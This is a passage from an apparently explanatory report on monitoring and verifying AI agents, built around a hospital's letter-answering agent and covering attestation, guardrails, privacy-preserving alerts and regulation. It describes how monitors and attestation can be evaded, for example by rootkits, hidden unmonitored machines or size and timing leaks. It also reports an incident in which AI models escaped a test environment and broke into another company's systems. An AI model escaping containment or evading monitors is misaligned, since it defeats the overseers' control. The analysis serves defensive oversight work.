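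Outsiders can check only part of this. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs but keeps the models and their system prompts private. If Meta replaced a classifier, researchers would see a new hash in the log but could not tell what the new classifier detects.

The design has also had serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections. The security company's full audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), reports that the system did not mask the size of the model's output. This matters for monitoring because, if a guardrail replaces a long summary with a short standard refusal, anyone watching the encrypted traffic may be able to recognise the refusal by its length. Padding every reply to the same size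 would prevent this.

### Anthropic's confidential inference design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a system that the company was still researching. A small trusted program, the loader, decrypts prompts and passes them to the chips that run the model. The loader gets its decryption keys only if attestation succeeds. Most of the surrounding software handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it often without putting confidentiality at risk.

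Anthropic suggests that the loader might later require a safety classifier's signature before running the model. An operator could not skip the classifier, because the loader would reject unsigned requests. But the classifier would have to sign before the model had written a reply, so unlike Anthropic's exchange classifier, it could not judge the request and reply together.

Before reaching the loader, the prompt also passes through another server, which decrypts, processes and re-encrypts it. A monitor could read the prompt there, but the hospital would then have to trust that server too, and Anthropic's post defers discussion of its security.

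Pattern Labs and Anthropic's report *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says customers should ideally be able to confirm that the system doesn't save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. It offers no design for detecting misuse when data is handled this way. Anthropic calls the work an early sketch and does not promise a product.

### Four possible arrangements

The hospital could combine several kinds of monitoring, each of which reveals different information:

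| Arrangement | What the supplier learns | What the hospital learns | Misuse that can stay hidden | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor in the TEE releases only an alert | Nothing about the content, if the alert goes encrypted to the hospital | Which message broke which rule | Misuse the rules don't cover, and patterns across requests | Meta runs classifiers in TEEs, but hides their results |
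| Aggregate statistics | Approximate totals | The same totals | Rare cases, and who was involved | Part of Meta's design for a WhatsApp feature |
| Encrypted logs opened under stated conditions | Little until someone opens them | Full records, once opened | Misuse that nobody has a reason to look for | Proposal |
| Monitoring of tools and network traffic | Which services the agent contacts | Which records it opened and which messages it sent | Harmful text that breaks no access rule | Possible with ordinary server logs |

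### Releasing only an alert

As with any attested guardrail, the hospital could check before sending any letters that the monitor and its rules were in place. An alert might contain only a message number and a rule number. The hospital has the original letter, so its staff can read it and dismiss a false alarm.

A consumer service usually has nobody who can decide how to handle flagged text without reading a stranger's messages. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proposes sending the text to a second private AI system, which has its own privacy rules and decides what to do. No person needs to read the text, but the second system may repeat the first one's mistakes.

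An alert can leak data even if it contains no text. If a rule flags letters that mention suicide, a supplier that knows when a certain patient wrote and sees an alert leave the server seconds later learns something very private. Whoever writes the rules could learn more by adding narrow ones. Each rule acts as a yes-or-no question, and each answer can halve the number of people the letter might be about, so 20 answers can single out one person among a million (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million).

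To limit this, the hospital should approve the rules and require the attestation quote to cover their hash. The monitor could also send alerts in batches at fixed times, padded to the same size, even when there is nothing to report. With hourly batches, staff may not learn of a problem for an hour, so the guardrail would have to block dangerous actions immediately. A blocked action can also reveal information to the supplier if it notices that an expected message was never sent.

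The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that auditors of a comparable service found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses. The leak could unmask users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low, partly because many people use the system at once. This protection would be weaker on a server that handles only one hospital's letters, because it would have much less traffic.

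### Publishing only totals

Meta (2026) describes this arrangement for Scam Alert, a WhatsApp feature that looks for scams on the user's own phone. Confidential virtual machines count the warnings and users' responses, and WhatsApp receives only differentially private totals. Differential privacy adds random noise so that one person's data has little effect on the published result. For any possible result, and for two sets of data that differ by one person, it requires:

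probability with the person ≤ e^ε × probability without the person

The same limit applies in the other direction. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise. If ε is 0.5, including one patient can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65.

Suppose the hospital's guardrail blocks replies to three patients in a day, and the count includes each patient at most once. With ε = 0.5, a standard method adds noise that averages about 2 in size and stays below 6 about 95% of the time. The supplier would notice a jump from 3 to 60, which might mean that an update had broken something, but not a fourth blocked reply, even if it contained another patient's full record.

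Repeated reports weaken the protection. If the same patient could appear in all 30 daily totals in a month, the values of ε could add up to 15. The limit on the factor would then rise from 1.65 to about 3.3 million, which is no useful guarantee. The supplier must therefore publish less often or add more noise.

### Opening encrypted logs under stated conditions

The TEE could instead encrypt a full record of each request before storing it outside. Nobody could read the record unless certain conditions were met, such as an alert and the agreement of two parties.

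Splitting the decryption key can enforce the second condition. Suppose the key is 58. The hospital holds the number 81 and an outside auditor holds 74. Their sum is 155, which leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 97. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own number alone, but together they can recover it. Real systems use far larger numbers.

Such logs would restore the missing history. Attestation-based key release, which also protects model weights, could give the key only to an approved search program inside a TEE. That program could look for patterns over several months and report only the suspicious ones. A separate key for each month would limit the damage if someone stole one.

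A service that keeps these logs cannot also promise, as Apple does, to retain nothing after the reply. Courts may demand any records that exist, and the key holders may have to decrypt them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats.

OpenAI has announced a long-term plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even the company cannot read them. Automated systems would still look for safety problems and might pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. One essayist doubts that this access will stay limited, because a provider that can see messages meeting certain criteria can widen the criteria. The essayist suggests that providers publish verifiable figures on how often they use such exceptions. Putting the criteria in measured software would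 also help if outsiders can read them and not just their hash.

The hospital is in an easier position than a chatbot's users. It already keeps its patients' letters, so it could store the encrypted log and hold the keys itself. But this wouldn't help the developer investigate misuse by the hospital's staff unless an outside party could also open the log.

### Watching the tools and the network

The hospital runs the patient database and could also run the mail server. Logs from these systems show which records the agent opened and where it sent messages, even if nobody can see inside the supplier's machine. The agent's account links its actions over months, so the hospital can search for patterns without asking the supplier to keep a history. The hospital can catch the clerk who looks up neighbours only if the agent passes on the identity of the person giving the instruction, because the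 database otherwise records only the agent's account.

These logs would not show that a reply sent to the right patient gave the wrong dose of a medicine. The mail server or the guardrail might catch the error if it also read the reply, but another system would then have access to medical data.

Tools can leak what the TEE protects. For example, Meta AI's private chats in WhatsApp can search the web. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that these searches are not linked to the user's identity and that users can switch them off. The search company still needs the words of the query. If the hospital's agent searched for a rare disease and the name of a village, the query alone might identify the patient.

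### A second machine without the monitor

Gloria Z points out that an operator could run an unmonitored model on a second virtual machine. The attestation from the first machine would not reveal the second. The second machine still could not read the hospital's letters if the hospital's software encrypted them only for the machine that passed the check.

A regulator who wants to know that every model in a data centre is monitored has a harder task. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose operator hides 1% of the capacity:

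10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ hidden operations per second

At that rate, the operator would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Gloria Z, who wrote the analysis as a MIRI fellow, suggests comparing the declared work with the site's power use and network traffic. These measurements don't require anyone to read users' messages, but it is unclear whether they are detailed enough to expose such a small share.

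## When the layers disagree or fail together

When a letter arrives, the hospital's verifier may hold a build record that is months old, a hardware quote from the server's launch and monitor results from the last second. It has to combine these into one decision about whether the agent may read the letter.

### Evidence of different ages

Suppose a letter arrives at 10:00 on 7 October. Each piece of evidence describes a different moment:

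| Evidence | Moment it describes | What could have changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Build record for the guardrail | 3 March, when the build finished | Not the file, if its hash still matches. But someone may have found a flaw in it or revoked the signer's key |
| Launch measurements, in a quote signed at 09:59 | 1 October, when the server started | Anything in the memory of a running program |
| Monitor result | One second ago | Very little, if the monitor itself is intact |

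A single age limit for all three kinds of evidence would make little sense. The build record can stay useful for years as long as the verifier checks for revoked keys and newly discovered flaws, but the launch measurements become less informative every hour, even with a fresh signature.

The newest evidence also depends on the older evidence. The hospital can trust the monitor's result only if the attestation quote shows that the approved monitor started and the build record shows where that monitor came from. A verifier should therefore check the hardware first, then the software, then the software's reports.

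### Why the order of checks matters

*Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) gives the example of a company that admits a computer to its network only after a virus scan. One component checks the virus checker, another checks the kernel, and the virus checker scans everything else.

If the virus checker scans the system before it is itself examined, an attacker who took it over months ago can make it report a clean system, then restore the original program before the examination, so every result looks good. If the examination comes first, the attacker has to take over the virus checker in the short gap before the scan, or else corrupt something deeper, such as the component that examines it.

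Rowe proves more generally that when a system measures its deeper components first, an attacker can escape detection only through a recent or a deep corruption. The hospital's monitor corresponds to the virus checker, so each round of checks should examine the kernel, then the monitor, before accepting the monitor's report on the agent. The evidence must also show that the checks happened in that order. Rowe warns that quotes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) don't always show this, and proposes a way to bundle them that does under certain assumptions.

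Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that RFC 9334, the standard vocabulary for attestation, doesn't settle which combinations of evidence make sense or which orders are reliable. They built a layered system for a computer that passes emails from a restricted network to a more open one, and measured a performance overhead of about 1.3%. They mainly advise limiting how programs can interact, so that the result depends on a few components that a verifier can measure. That is easier for four fixed programs that filter email than for an agent that chooses its own steps.

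They also warn against relying on a trusted execution environment (TEE) alone. Linux inside a TEE is just as vulnerable to malicious input and to rootkits, which hide in the kernel, as Linux outside one.

### Merging results from several verifiers

The hospital may need separate verifiers for the CPU and GPU, because each chip maker knows its own products best. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes two arrangements. A lead verifier can split up the evidence, send each part to a specialist and merge the results. Alternatively, the verifiers can form a chain in which each appraises its own part and passes everything on.

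In both arrangements, one verifier checks that the evidence is fresh. The nonce or timestamp must accompany the evidence and the partial results, so that nobody can combine today's CPU result with last month's GPU result. The draft leaves the overall verdict to the lead verifier's policy, so it doesn't specify what the hospital should do when the parts disagree.

### A clean log from the wrong machine

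Under the two-verdict scheme described earlier, an action can be authorised while the platform is contested. Sokolov calls this the most interesting failure.

Suppose the server's quote matched the reference values at 09:00, but at 10:00 the operating system's measurement no longer matches. The log for that hour lists 40 replies, all sent to the right patients. The log offers little reassurance, because software on the same machine wrote it, and an attacker who altered the operating system could also have removed an entry.

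There may be an innocent explanation. The supplier could have restarted the server with an updated operating system before the verifier received the new reference value. That would also produce a clean log, so the log cannot help the hospital choose between the explanations. It needs evidence from elsewhere:

- A signed build record may show that the unfamiliar measurement belongs to a genuine update.
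- The hospital's own mail server may show 40 messages, or it may show 41.

If there is a 41st message, the log is incomplete. If both checks support the innocent explanation, the hospital can approve the new measurement and resume. Until then, it should stop sending letters and treat every reply since 09:00 as unverified.

### A bad log from the right machine

Suppose every measurement matches, including the measurement of the program that writes the log, but the log shows that the agent sent a patient's record to an unknown address. The matching measurements make the log more believable, because the hospital knows which code wrote it.

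Moving the agent to another server would probably not help, since the approved software would behave the same way there. Investigators should look at the agent's instructions and permissions, and at the letter it had just read. Meanwhile, the hospital could withdraw the agent's permission to send messages and let it draft replies for staff to check.

Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a harder case, in which each step is permitted but nobody approved the combined result. An agent allowed to open records, write summaries and share those summaries with another clinic might end up sharing far more than any one task required. A verifier that judges each step separately could mark every result "authorised" and "attested", so only a check on the whole sequence would raise an alarm.

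The hospital could agree on its responses in advance:

| Platform evidence | Action log | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Authorised | Continue |
| Doesn't match | Authorised | Stop, and compare the log with outside records |
| Matches | Unauthorised | Restrict the agent's permissions and investigate what it read |
| Doesn't match | Unauthorised | Stop, revoke the agent's access and preserve the evidence |
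| Expired | Authorised | Request a new quote, and stop if none arrives by a deadline |
| Matches | Incomplete | Allow drafts only, and investigate |

Stopping the agent also leaves patients waiting for answers. Thomas and colleagues describe attestation as a game that the verifier loses by accepting a corrupted system. A verifier that rejects everything would never lose this game, but it would be useless. The hospital therefore needs staff who can answer urgent letters whenever the agent is offline.

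### How MITRE's framework combines verdicts

A working group led by MITRE has published more specific rules. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, divide the evidence into three layers:

- **Platform** covers the processor, its firmware and, where required, every GPU. The verdict is pass or fail.
- **Image** covers the operating system, programs, model files and guardrail settings. The verdict is again pass or fail.
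- **Runtime** covers changes to the kernel and the behaviour of running programs, such as the network connections they open. The verdict can be pass, alert or fail.

A fail in any layer makes the overall verdict a fail, whatever the other layers report. An alert without a fail lets the system continue but notifies the relying party. The organisations involved can decide what counts as a fail within a layer, but they can't change the rule for combining the layers.

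Under these rules, the clean log from the wrong machine leads to an immediate loss of trust. The bad log from the right machine results in a failure only if the agent broke a runtime rule, such as by contacting a server not on an approved list. Sending a record to the wrong patient through the approved mail server would probably pass, as with AEGIS, the monitor for computing clusters.

The draft also deals with the age of evidence. Software checks run at start-up and whenever someone replaces a packaged program. Runtime checks run every 60 seconds by default, and the system records a fail if reports stop for twice that long. A restart cancels all earlier trust. After a fail, the draft recommends withdrawing the keys that the system needs for its data and starting a replacement, which must pass every check itself.

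Some exposure remains between checks. Spina and colleagues recommend that a program's identity credentials last no longer than two or three check intervals. With checks every 60 seconds, if an attacker strikes just after one check, a credential renewed shortly before the next could remain valid for another 180 seconds. The attacker could therefore hold valid credentials for about four minutes unless someone revokes them sooner.

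The framework is right to give the lower layers a veto, because good behaviour reported by a corrupted machine is weak evidence. Its rules are less complete on the order of measurement. They combine the kernel and program verdicts without requiring the kernel check to come first in each round, even though Rowe, who co-wrote the framework, showed why that order matters.

The veto also means that a single false alarm can shut down a server. A server checked once a minute is checked 525,600 times a year, so if one check in 100,000 wrongly ended in a fail, the server would shut down about five times a year. Operators can reduce this problem by running behavioural checks in a learning mode, which produces alerts instead of fails, until they have adjusted the rules.

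The runtime layer monitors an AI system's processes and connections, but not the content of its messages. Spina and colleagues exclude hidden instructions in prompts from the framework's scope, and they leave the detection of changes in a model's outputs to external monitoring tools. The hospital would still need a guardrail that checks the model's replies.

The framework is also unfinished. The project's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, invited comments on the draft until 31 August 2026. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the proposed defences against a reference implementation. Two companies with products in this area, Fr0ntierX and Invary, helped write the framework. Invary's *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* advertises the company's own product as an implementation of the runtime layer.

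### Why the layers don't multiply

Suppose hardware attestation misses 1% of faults and a behavioural monitor misses 10%. We can multiply these figures to conclude that both miss 0.1% of faults only if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely.

Without that assumption, the two figures only set limits. If the layers miss a fault with probabilities a and b, then:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ probability that both miss ≤ min(a, b)

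The upper limit holds because any fault that both layers miss is counted in each layer's own misses. The lower limit holds because a + b counts the joint misses twice, so subtracting them once gives the share of faults that at least one layer misses. That share can't exceed 1, so the joint misses must be at least a + b − 1.

For 10,000 faults, the example looks like this:

| How the misses overlap | Attestation misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
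|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Only by chance | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| As much as possible | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the last row, anything that defeats attestation also defeats the monitor, so 1% of faults get past both. That is ten times the figure obtained by multiplying their separate miss rates.

A shared weakness can increase the number of faults that both layers miss even if it causes only some of each layer's misses. Suppose one weakness hides 50 of the 10,000 faults from both layers. Of the remaining 9,950, attestation misses 50 and the monitor misses 950, so by chance both miss about five. In total, both layers miss about 55 faults, instead of the ten expected if their misses were independent. Adding a third layer with the same weakness could not reduce the total below 50, whereas removing the weakness would leave about five.

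These averages also hide differences between kinds of fault. Attestation may catch nearly every altered operating system, but it misses every case where the approved model follows instructions hidden in a letter. For that fault, a is 1, and the chance that both layers miss it is the monitor's miss rate of 10%. An attacker can choose the kind of fault, so the hospital should estimate the miss rate for each kind separately.

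If a failure in either layer stops the agent, and the two layers raise false alarms in 1% and 2% of checks, the agent is stopped wrongly in 2–3% of checks, depending on how often the false alarms coincide. Extra layers can therefore cause more interruptions without catching many more faults.

### Causes that layers share

Several parts of the hospital's assurance stack could fail for the same reason:

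| Shared cause | Evidence that could fail together | What might still reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has one chip maker's signing key | Quotes, proofs that a guardrail ran, and decisions to release a model's key | Records from the hospital's own systems |
| One operator runs every verifier | Verdicts on the CPU, GPU and software | A separate verifier that examines the original evidence |
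| One compromised host feeds every log | Action records, system-call records and alerts | Logs from the patient database and mail server |
| Someone approved a wrong setting | Quotes, provenance checks and the guardrail | A test of the complete agent, or a second person who reads the settings |

Signing keys matter most because so much other evidence depends on them. A thief who extracts one could forge the attestation quote that supports a guardrail's proof, and the proof could then no longer be trusted. MITRE's threat model assumes that signing keys, the chips and the relying party's own system are sound, so its framework offers no defence against key theft.

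The framework addresses verifiers that an attacker has compromised or a government has coerced. Spina and colleagues ask suppliers to disclose whether any verification service, run by a cloud company or a chip maker, sits between the chip and the relying party. A hospital can then refuse evidence that passed through such a service, but it would still depend on the chip maker's keys. Deshpande and colleagues also acknowledge that a lead verifier is a single point of failure, however many specialist verifiers are under it.

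In another respect, MITRE's design can create a shared cause of failure. It places the program that judges the evidence inside the TEE or next to it, so that private details need not leave the machine and gigabytes of kernel data need not be sent at every check. But if the judging program runs on the same kernel as the agent, a rootkit could deceive both it and the monitor. Spina and colleagues also allow the program to run at a higher hardware privilege level, which should be safer. They recommend measuring its settings as well, because a tampered program could issue false passes with valid signatures.

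Copying results to a public log doesn't fully solve this, because a compromised judge could send the same false pass to both the log and the relying party. The draft claims that any difference between the two would prove dishonesty, but in this case there would be no difference to find.

### The Hugging Face incident

When OPAQUE announced TRACE, it cited an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The following analysis of which layers could have produced useful evidence is not a finding from an investigation.

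If the servers were running the models and software that OpenAI intended, hardware attestation would have reported nothing wrong. Provenance records would also have been in order, because OpenAI knew where its own models came from. Neither kind of evidence covers how an approved model behaves.

Behavioural monitoring could have been much more useful. A network monitor could have flagged an unapproved connection out of the restricted test environment without analysing what the models were doing, since such a connection is suspicious whatever it contains. Individual actions are harder to judge when a test involves hacking, because attacking a system is the assigned task, so the monitor needs a list of permitted targets.

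Someone would also have needed to review the monitor's results promptly, because a review a week later can explain an attack but not stop it. Any logs that Hugging Face kept would have come from machines that OpenAI didn't run, so a fault in OpenAI's monitoring could not have interrupted them in the same way.

Adding attestation and provenance to a monitor would have improved detection of this kind of fault very little. If the monitor missed 10% of such attacks, all three layers together would have missed about 10%.

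### A misconfigured test environment

A test can also go wrong without an escape. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills on practice systems, but a wrong setting gives the model access to real organisations' systems and it attacks one of them.

Hardware attestation might help here, depending on where the mistake was. If the test environment's settings differed from the approved ones, a quote that covered those settings would fail verification before the model started work. If someone had approved the wrong settings, the quote would match them and pass verification despite the mistake. Ordinary measurements of the model and operating system would look correct in both cases.

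A behavioural monitor could contain the same mistake. If its rules assumed that every reachable system was part of the test, it would class an attack on a real organisation as normal test behaviour. A network monitor with its own list of permitted destinations could raise an alarm at the first outside connection, unless someone had copied the list from the faulty settings.

Provenance could help organisations that receive the model's output. If the model published a malicious software package, an organisation that ran only pre-approved packages and checked their hashes would reject it.

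## How ready the layers are and who can require the evidence

If the hospital asked for all of this evidence in its next tender, suppliers could deliver only some of it today. Some exists only in research prototypes, and some is technically available but no supplier is required to provide it.

### Ratings for twenty mechanisms

In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use. The ratings draw on academic papers and on the documentation of four large model services as it stood on 22 May: Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. The scale has four points:

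1. **Currently deployable:** a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production.
2. **Near-term:** the technology exists, but someone must integrate or scale it, which takes roughly two to three years.
3. **Requires R&D:** important components are missing, and developing them takes roughly five to ten years.
4. **Speculative:** the idea exists only in academic work.

These are the ratings closest to the hospital's concerns:

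| Mechanism | Rating | Evidence from the four providers |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE) | Near-term | The hardware is on sale, but none offers this through its model service |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each reply | Requires R&D | None offers it |
| A zero-knowledge proof for each reply | Requires R&D | None offers it |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Currently deployable | Anthropic and Google sign some of this data |
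| Reports of safety test results | Currently deployable | Three offer testing tools, but none signs the results |
| Readable reasoning | Currently deployable | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI show full text or summaries |
| Account identity and request logs | Currently deployable | All four |
| Output filters | Currently deployable | All four |
| Limits on what agents may do | Currently deployable | All four |
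| Energy use per request | Speculative | None reports it |

None of the twenty mechanisms covers signed model files or build records. The only one with "provenance" in its name logs which documents a model looked up before answering. The hospital therefore has to get its provenance evidence elsewhere, such as from the signed models that NVIDIA and IBM publish.

A "currently deployable" rating can also become out of date. The rating for test reports is based partly on OpenAI's testing service, which the company has scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026.

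### Fifteen deployable mechanisms, none adequate against a state

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as currently deployable, meaning that the technology is in production somewhere, often for billing or to prevent abuse. A mechanism with this rating may still fail to stop someone determined to get around it.

A separate analysis covers that question. It considers four kinds of attacker (developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model) at three levels of capability. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against two of them:

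| Attacker | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The hospital's supplier is a deployer, so the second row matters most. Only TEE attestation and signed tool calls are adequate against a moderately capable supplier that wants to cheat. The supplier operates most of the other mechanisms itself, so it can switch off its own filter or falsify its usage records.

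A state can go further by running the model on its own machines, where no commercial provider's logs, filters or account checks apply. Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: TEE attestation, signed tool calls and limits on the number of requests. The two that use cryptography are only partly effective because a state might compromise the signing keys. The case for request limits is weaker because it relies on Ansari's argument that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, which is not true of a state with enough machines of its own.

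Another rating looks inconsistent. Ansari considers TEE attestation adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not a low-capability one, although a defence that stops the stronger attacker should also stop the weaker one. The rating also assumes that providers already offer attestation through their model services. Nobody has independently repeated the ratings against attackers, so the counts in the table reflect one person's judgement.

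### How far a second rater agreed

An engineer with no other part in the paper repeated seven of Ansari's twenty readiness ratings and agreed with five. For the other two, signed tool calls and readable reasoning, the engineer chose "near-term" where Ansari had chosen "currently deployable".

Ansari summarises the agreement with a weighted kappa of 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce:

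kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The weighted version squares the number of steps between two ratings, so large differences count for more than small ones. Two of the seven pairs differ by one step, so the observed disagreement is 2/7, or about 0.29. To find the disagreement expected by chance, we pair each of Ansari's seven ratings with each of the engineer's seven and average the squared differences, which gives 54/49, or about 1.10. The weighted score is therefore 1 − 0.29/1.10, or about 0.74.

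With so few ratings, small choices change the result a lot. Counting every disagreement equally gives a kappa of 0.53, as Ansari acknowledges. Leaving out zero-knowledge proofs, an easy case that both raters placed at "requires R&D", lowers kappa to 0.33.

The total of fifteen depends on similar choices. If the engineer's two ratings replaced Ansari's, it would be thirteen. It would fall to twelve if safety test reports had to be signed and independently checkable, which Ansari says still requires R&D.

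### The companion hardware ratings

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms in a companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He rated TEE attestation on AI chips as "requires R&D", one step further from use than the September rating. The April rating concerns evidence strong enough for regulators, including evidence about training runs on hundreds or thousands of chips. It also partly reflects the single-GPU limit, which newer hardware has eased.

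The April and September scales define their ratings differently, although Ansari calls them identical. In April, a mechanism with a functional prototype could qualify as "currently deployable", whereas the September scale requires production use at a major provider. "Requires R&D" meant in April that no working prototype existed. PAL\*M is a working prototype of a certificate for each reply, so such certificates would rate higher by the April definitions than they do in September. Comparing totals between the papers would therefore be misleading.

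### From a component on sale to evidence on demand

Claims that a technology is "available" can refer to four quite different situations:

| Layer | Component on sale or free to use | Working prototype | Integrated service | Evidence an outsider can insist on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | CPUs and GPUs with a confidential mode | PAL\*M | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Only what a contract grants |
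| Provenance | Tools for signing models and software | Atlas, which records a model's history | Signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue | Only what a contract grants, beyond what developers choose to publish |
| Behavioural monitoring | Filters and safety classifiers | AEGIS, which monitors agents on computing clusters | Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code | Some logs, under a contract or the law |
| All three joined | The separate parts | Partial designs, such as the TRACE preview | No established service | No general right |

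The hospital's supplier can rent a GPU with a confidential mode today. It would still have to publish reference values, arrange for measured software to load the approved model, and keep the service running when a check fails. A prototype shows that some of these parts can work together, but it may skip steps a real service needs. ENCLAVEX, for example, skipped verifying its quotes.

Even a finished service may give outsiders few rights. Apple chooses to publish the software for Private Cloud Compute, and its users cannot demand another kind of evidence. Outsiders can insist on evidence only if they have a contract or law that grants access to it, a verifier that can read it, and a remedy if the supplier refuses.

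### What customers can obtain

If the supplier builds the agent on one of the four model services, the hospital can get plenty of logs but no hardware evidence about the model. According to Ansari, Google sells confidential virtual machines and Amazon sells Nitro Enclaves, but as of May 2026 neither had extended this protection to its model service. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference. Ansari attributes these gaps to product decisions rather than missing technology. Slower service and the difficulty of monitoring encrypted requests may have influenced those decisions.

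Existing logs vary between providers. Google can write requests and replies to a database that the customer owns. For other companies' models, this works only if the customer chooses a regional server address. Google's logs of who accessed data are off by default. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days unless the law requires longer, and approved customers can have their content excluded.

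However, the "customer" in these arrangements is usually the supplier, not the hospital. A log in the supplier's account is safe from changes by Google, but the supplier may still be able to alter it. The hospital should ask for a copy to go directly to an account it controls.

The signatures on reasoning and tool calls are also less useful to the hospital than their rating suggests. Anthropic signs a model's reasoning so its own service can recognise the text when a customer sends it back. Google does something similar, and one of its models rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. In both cases the provider checks its own signature. The hospital receives a string it can't read and has no independent way to confirm which model produced a reply.

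Filtering and data retention also depend on the platform through which a supplier uses a model. If a supplier uses one of Anthropic's models through Google, Google adds its own filter for images of child sexual abuse. For certain powerful models, Google also keeps prompts and replies for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention rules. The hospital's contract should name the platform as well as the model, because patients' letters may otherwise be stored somewhere the hospital did not expect.

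To receive hardware evidence, the hospital could require the supplier to:

- provide a new attestation quote on request, covering the model, the guardrail and their settings;
- let a verifier chosen by the hospital check it;
- obtain reference values from the developer or another independent party;
- give notice before changing the model, software or host;
- stop processing letters if a check fails or the quote is late.

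A supplier could try to meet these terms by running an open-weight model on rented confidential machines, but it could not meet them with the four model services as Ansari found them in May.

### What auditors and regulators can demand

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act do not require hardware attestation or specify how much weight an authority should give it. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 21 lets an authority request access to a provider's logs. Logs written entirely by the supplier's own software could satisfy these rules.

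The high-risk rules do not yet apply, and they may never cover the hospital's agent. A system's intended use determines which rules apply to it. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, but an agent that only confirms appointments might fall outside that category. If the supplier later let the agent decide which patients needed urgent care, the legal duties could change even though the model stayed the same.

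Marino and Lane (2026) explain in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* why logs alone would be weak evidence for a regulator. They propose software that continually checks whether an AI system complies with the law. The software would need current information about everything relevant to compliance, including logs, training data and human oversight. Some of this information would come from companies there is no reason to trust, so the software would have to verify it, sometimes without access to the underlying data.

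This kind of attestation would have to cover more than a hardware quote does, including facts such as whether a training dataset meets legal standards. Marino and Lane describe it as an open problem. They also consider a false finding of compliance especially harmful, because nobody then fixes the fault.

Other rules depend on what developers report about themselves. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this rule with a revoked US reporting requirement and the UK's voluntary approach. None of the three included an independent technical way to confirm how much computing power a developer had used. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models before release and does so by agreement with their developers.

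Stronger audits would need access to the hardware and the building that houses it. The same paper describes a framework for AI audits with four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors would inspect sites at short notice, verify hardware attestation, take some hardware apart and monitor continuously for deception. The framework's designers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

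Voluntary agreements don't give outsiders the same power. Ansari argues that self-regulation cannot support TEE attestation without an independent certifier, because the companies being examined would also set the standards. The Associated Press reported that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors. These auditors could provide some of that independence, but the accord has no legal force, so a hospital could not use it to compel a supplier to produce an attestation quote.

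### Verification between states

An agreement between governments is the hardest case, because the party under inspection owns the machines, controls the buildings and may influence the companies that made the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for such agreements. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed when it was published in July 2025.

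The proposal covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. For example, states might agree not to deploy a powerful model widely until they have tested whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Inspectors would have to confirm that the models and outputs a state declares are genuine and that the test results are true. They would also have to look for undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. Attestation helps mainly with declared work, because a hidden data centre doesn't send inspectors attestation quotes.

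| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what the chips did | Inspectors may not trust the chip maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements such as power use | Linking the measurements to a particular computation is an unsolved problem |
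| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff may stay loyal to the violator |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

### Workload certificates

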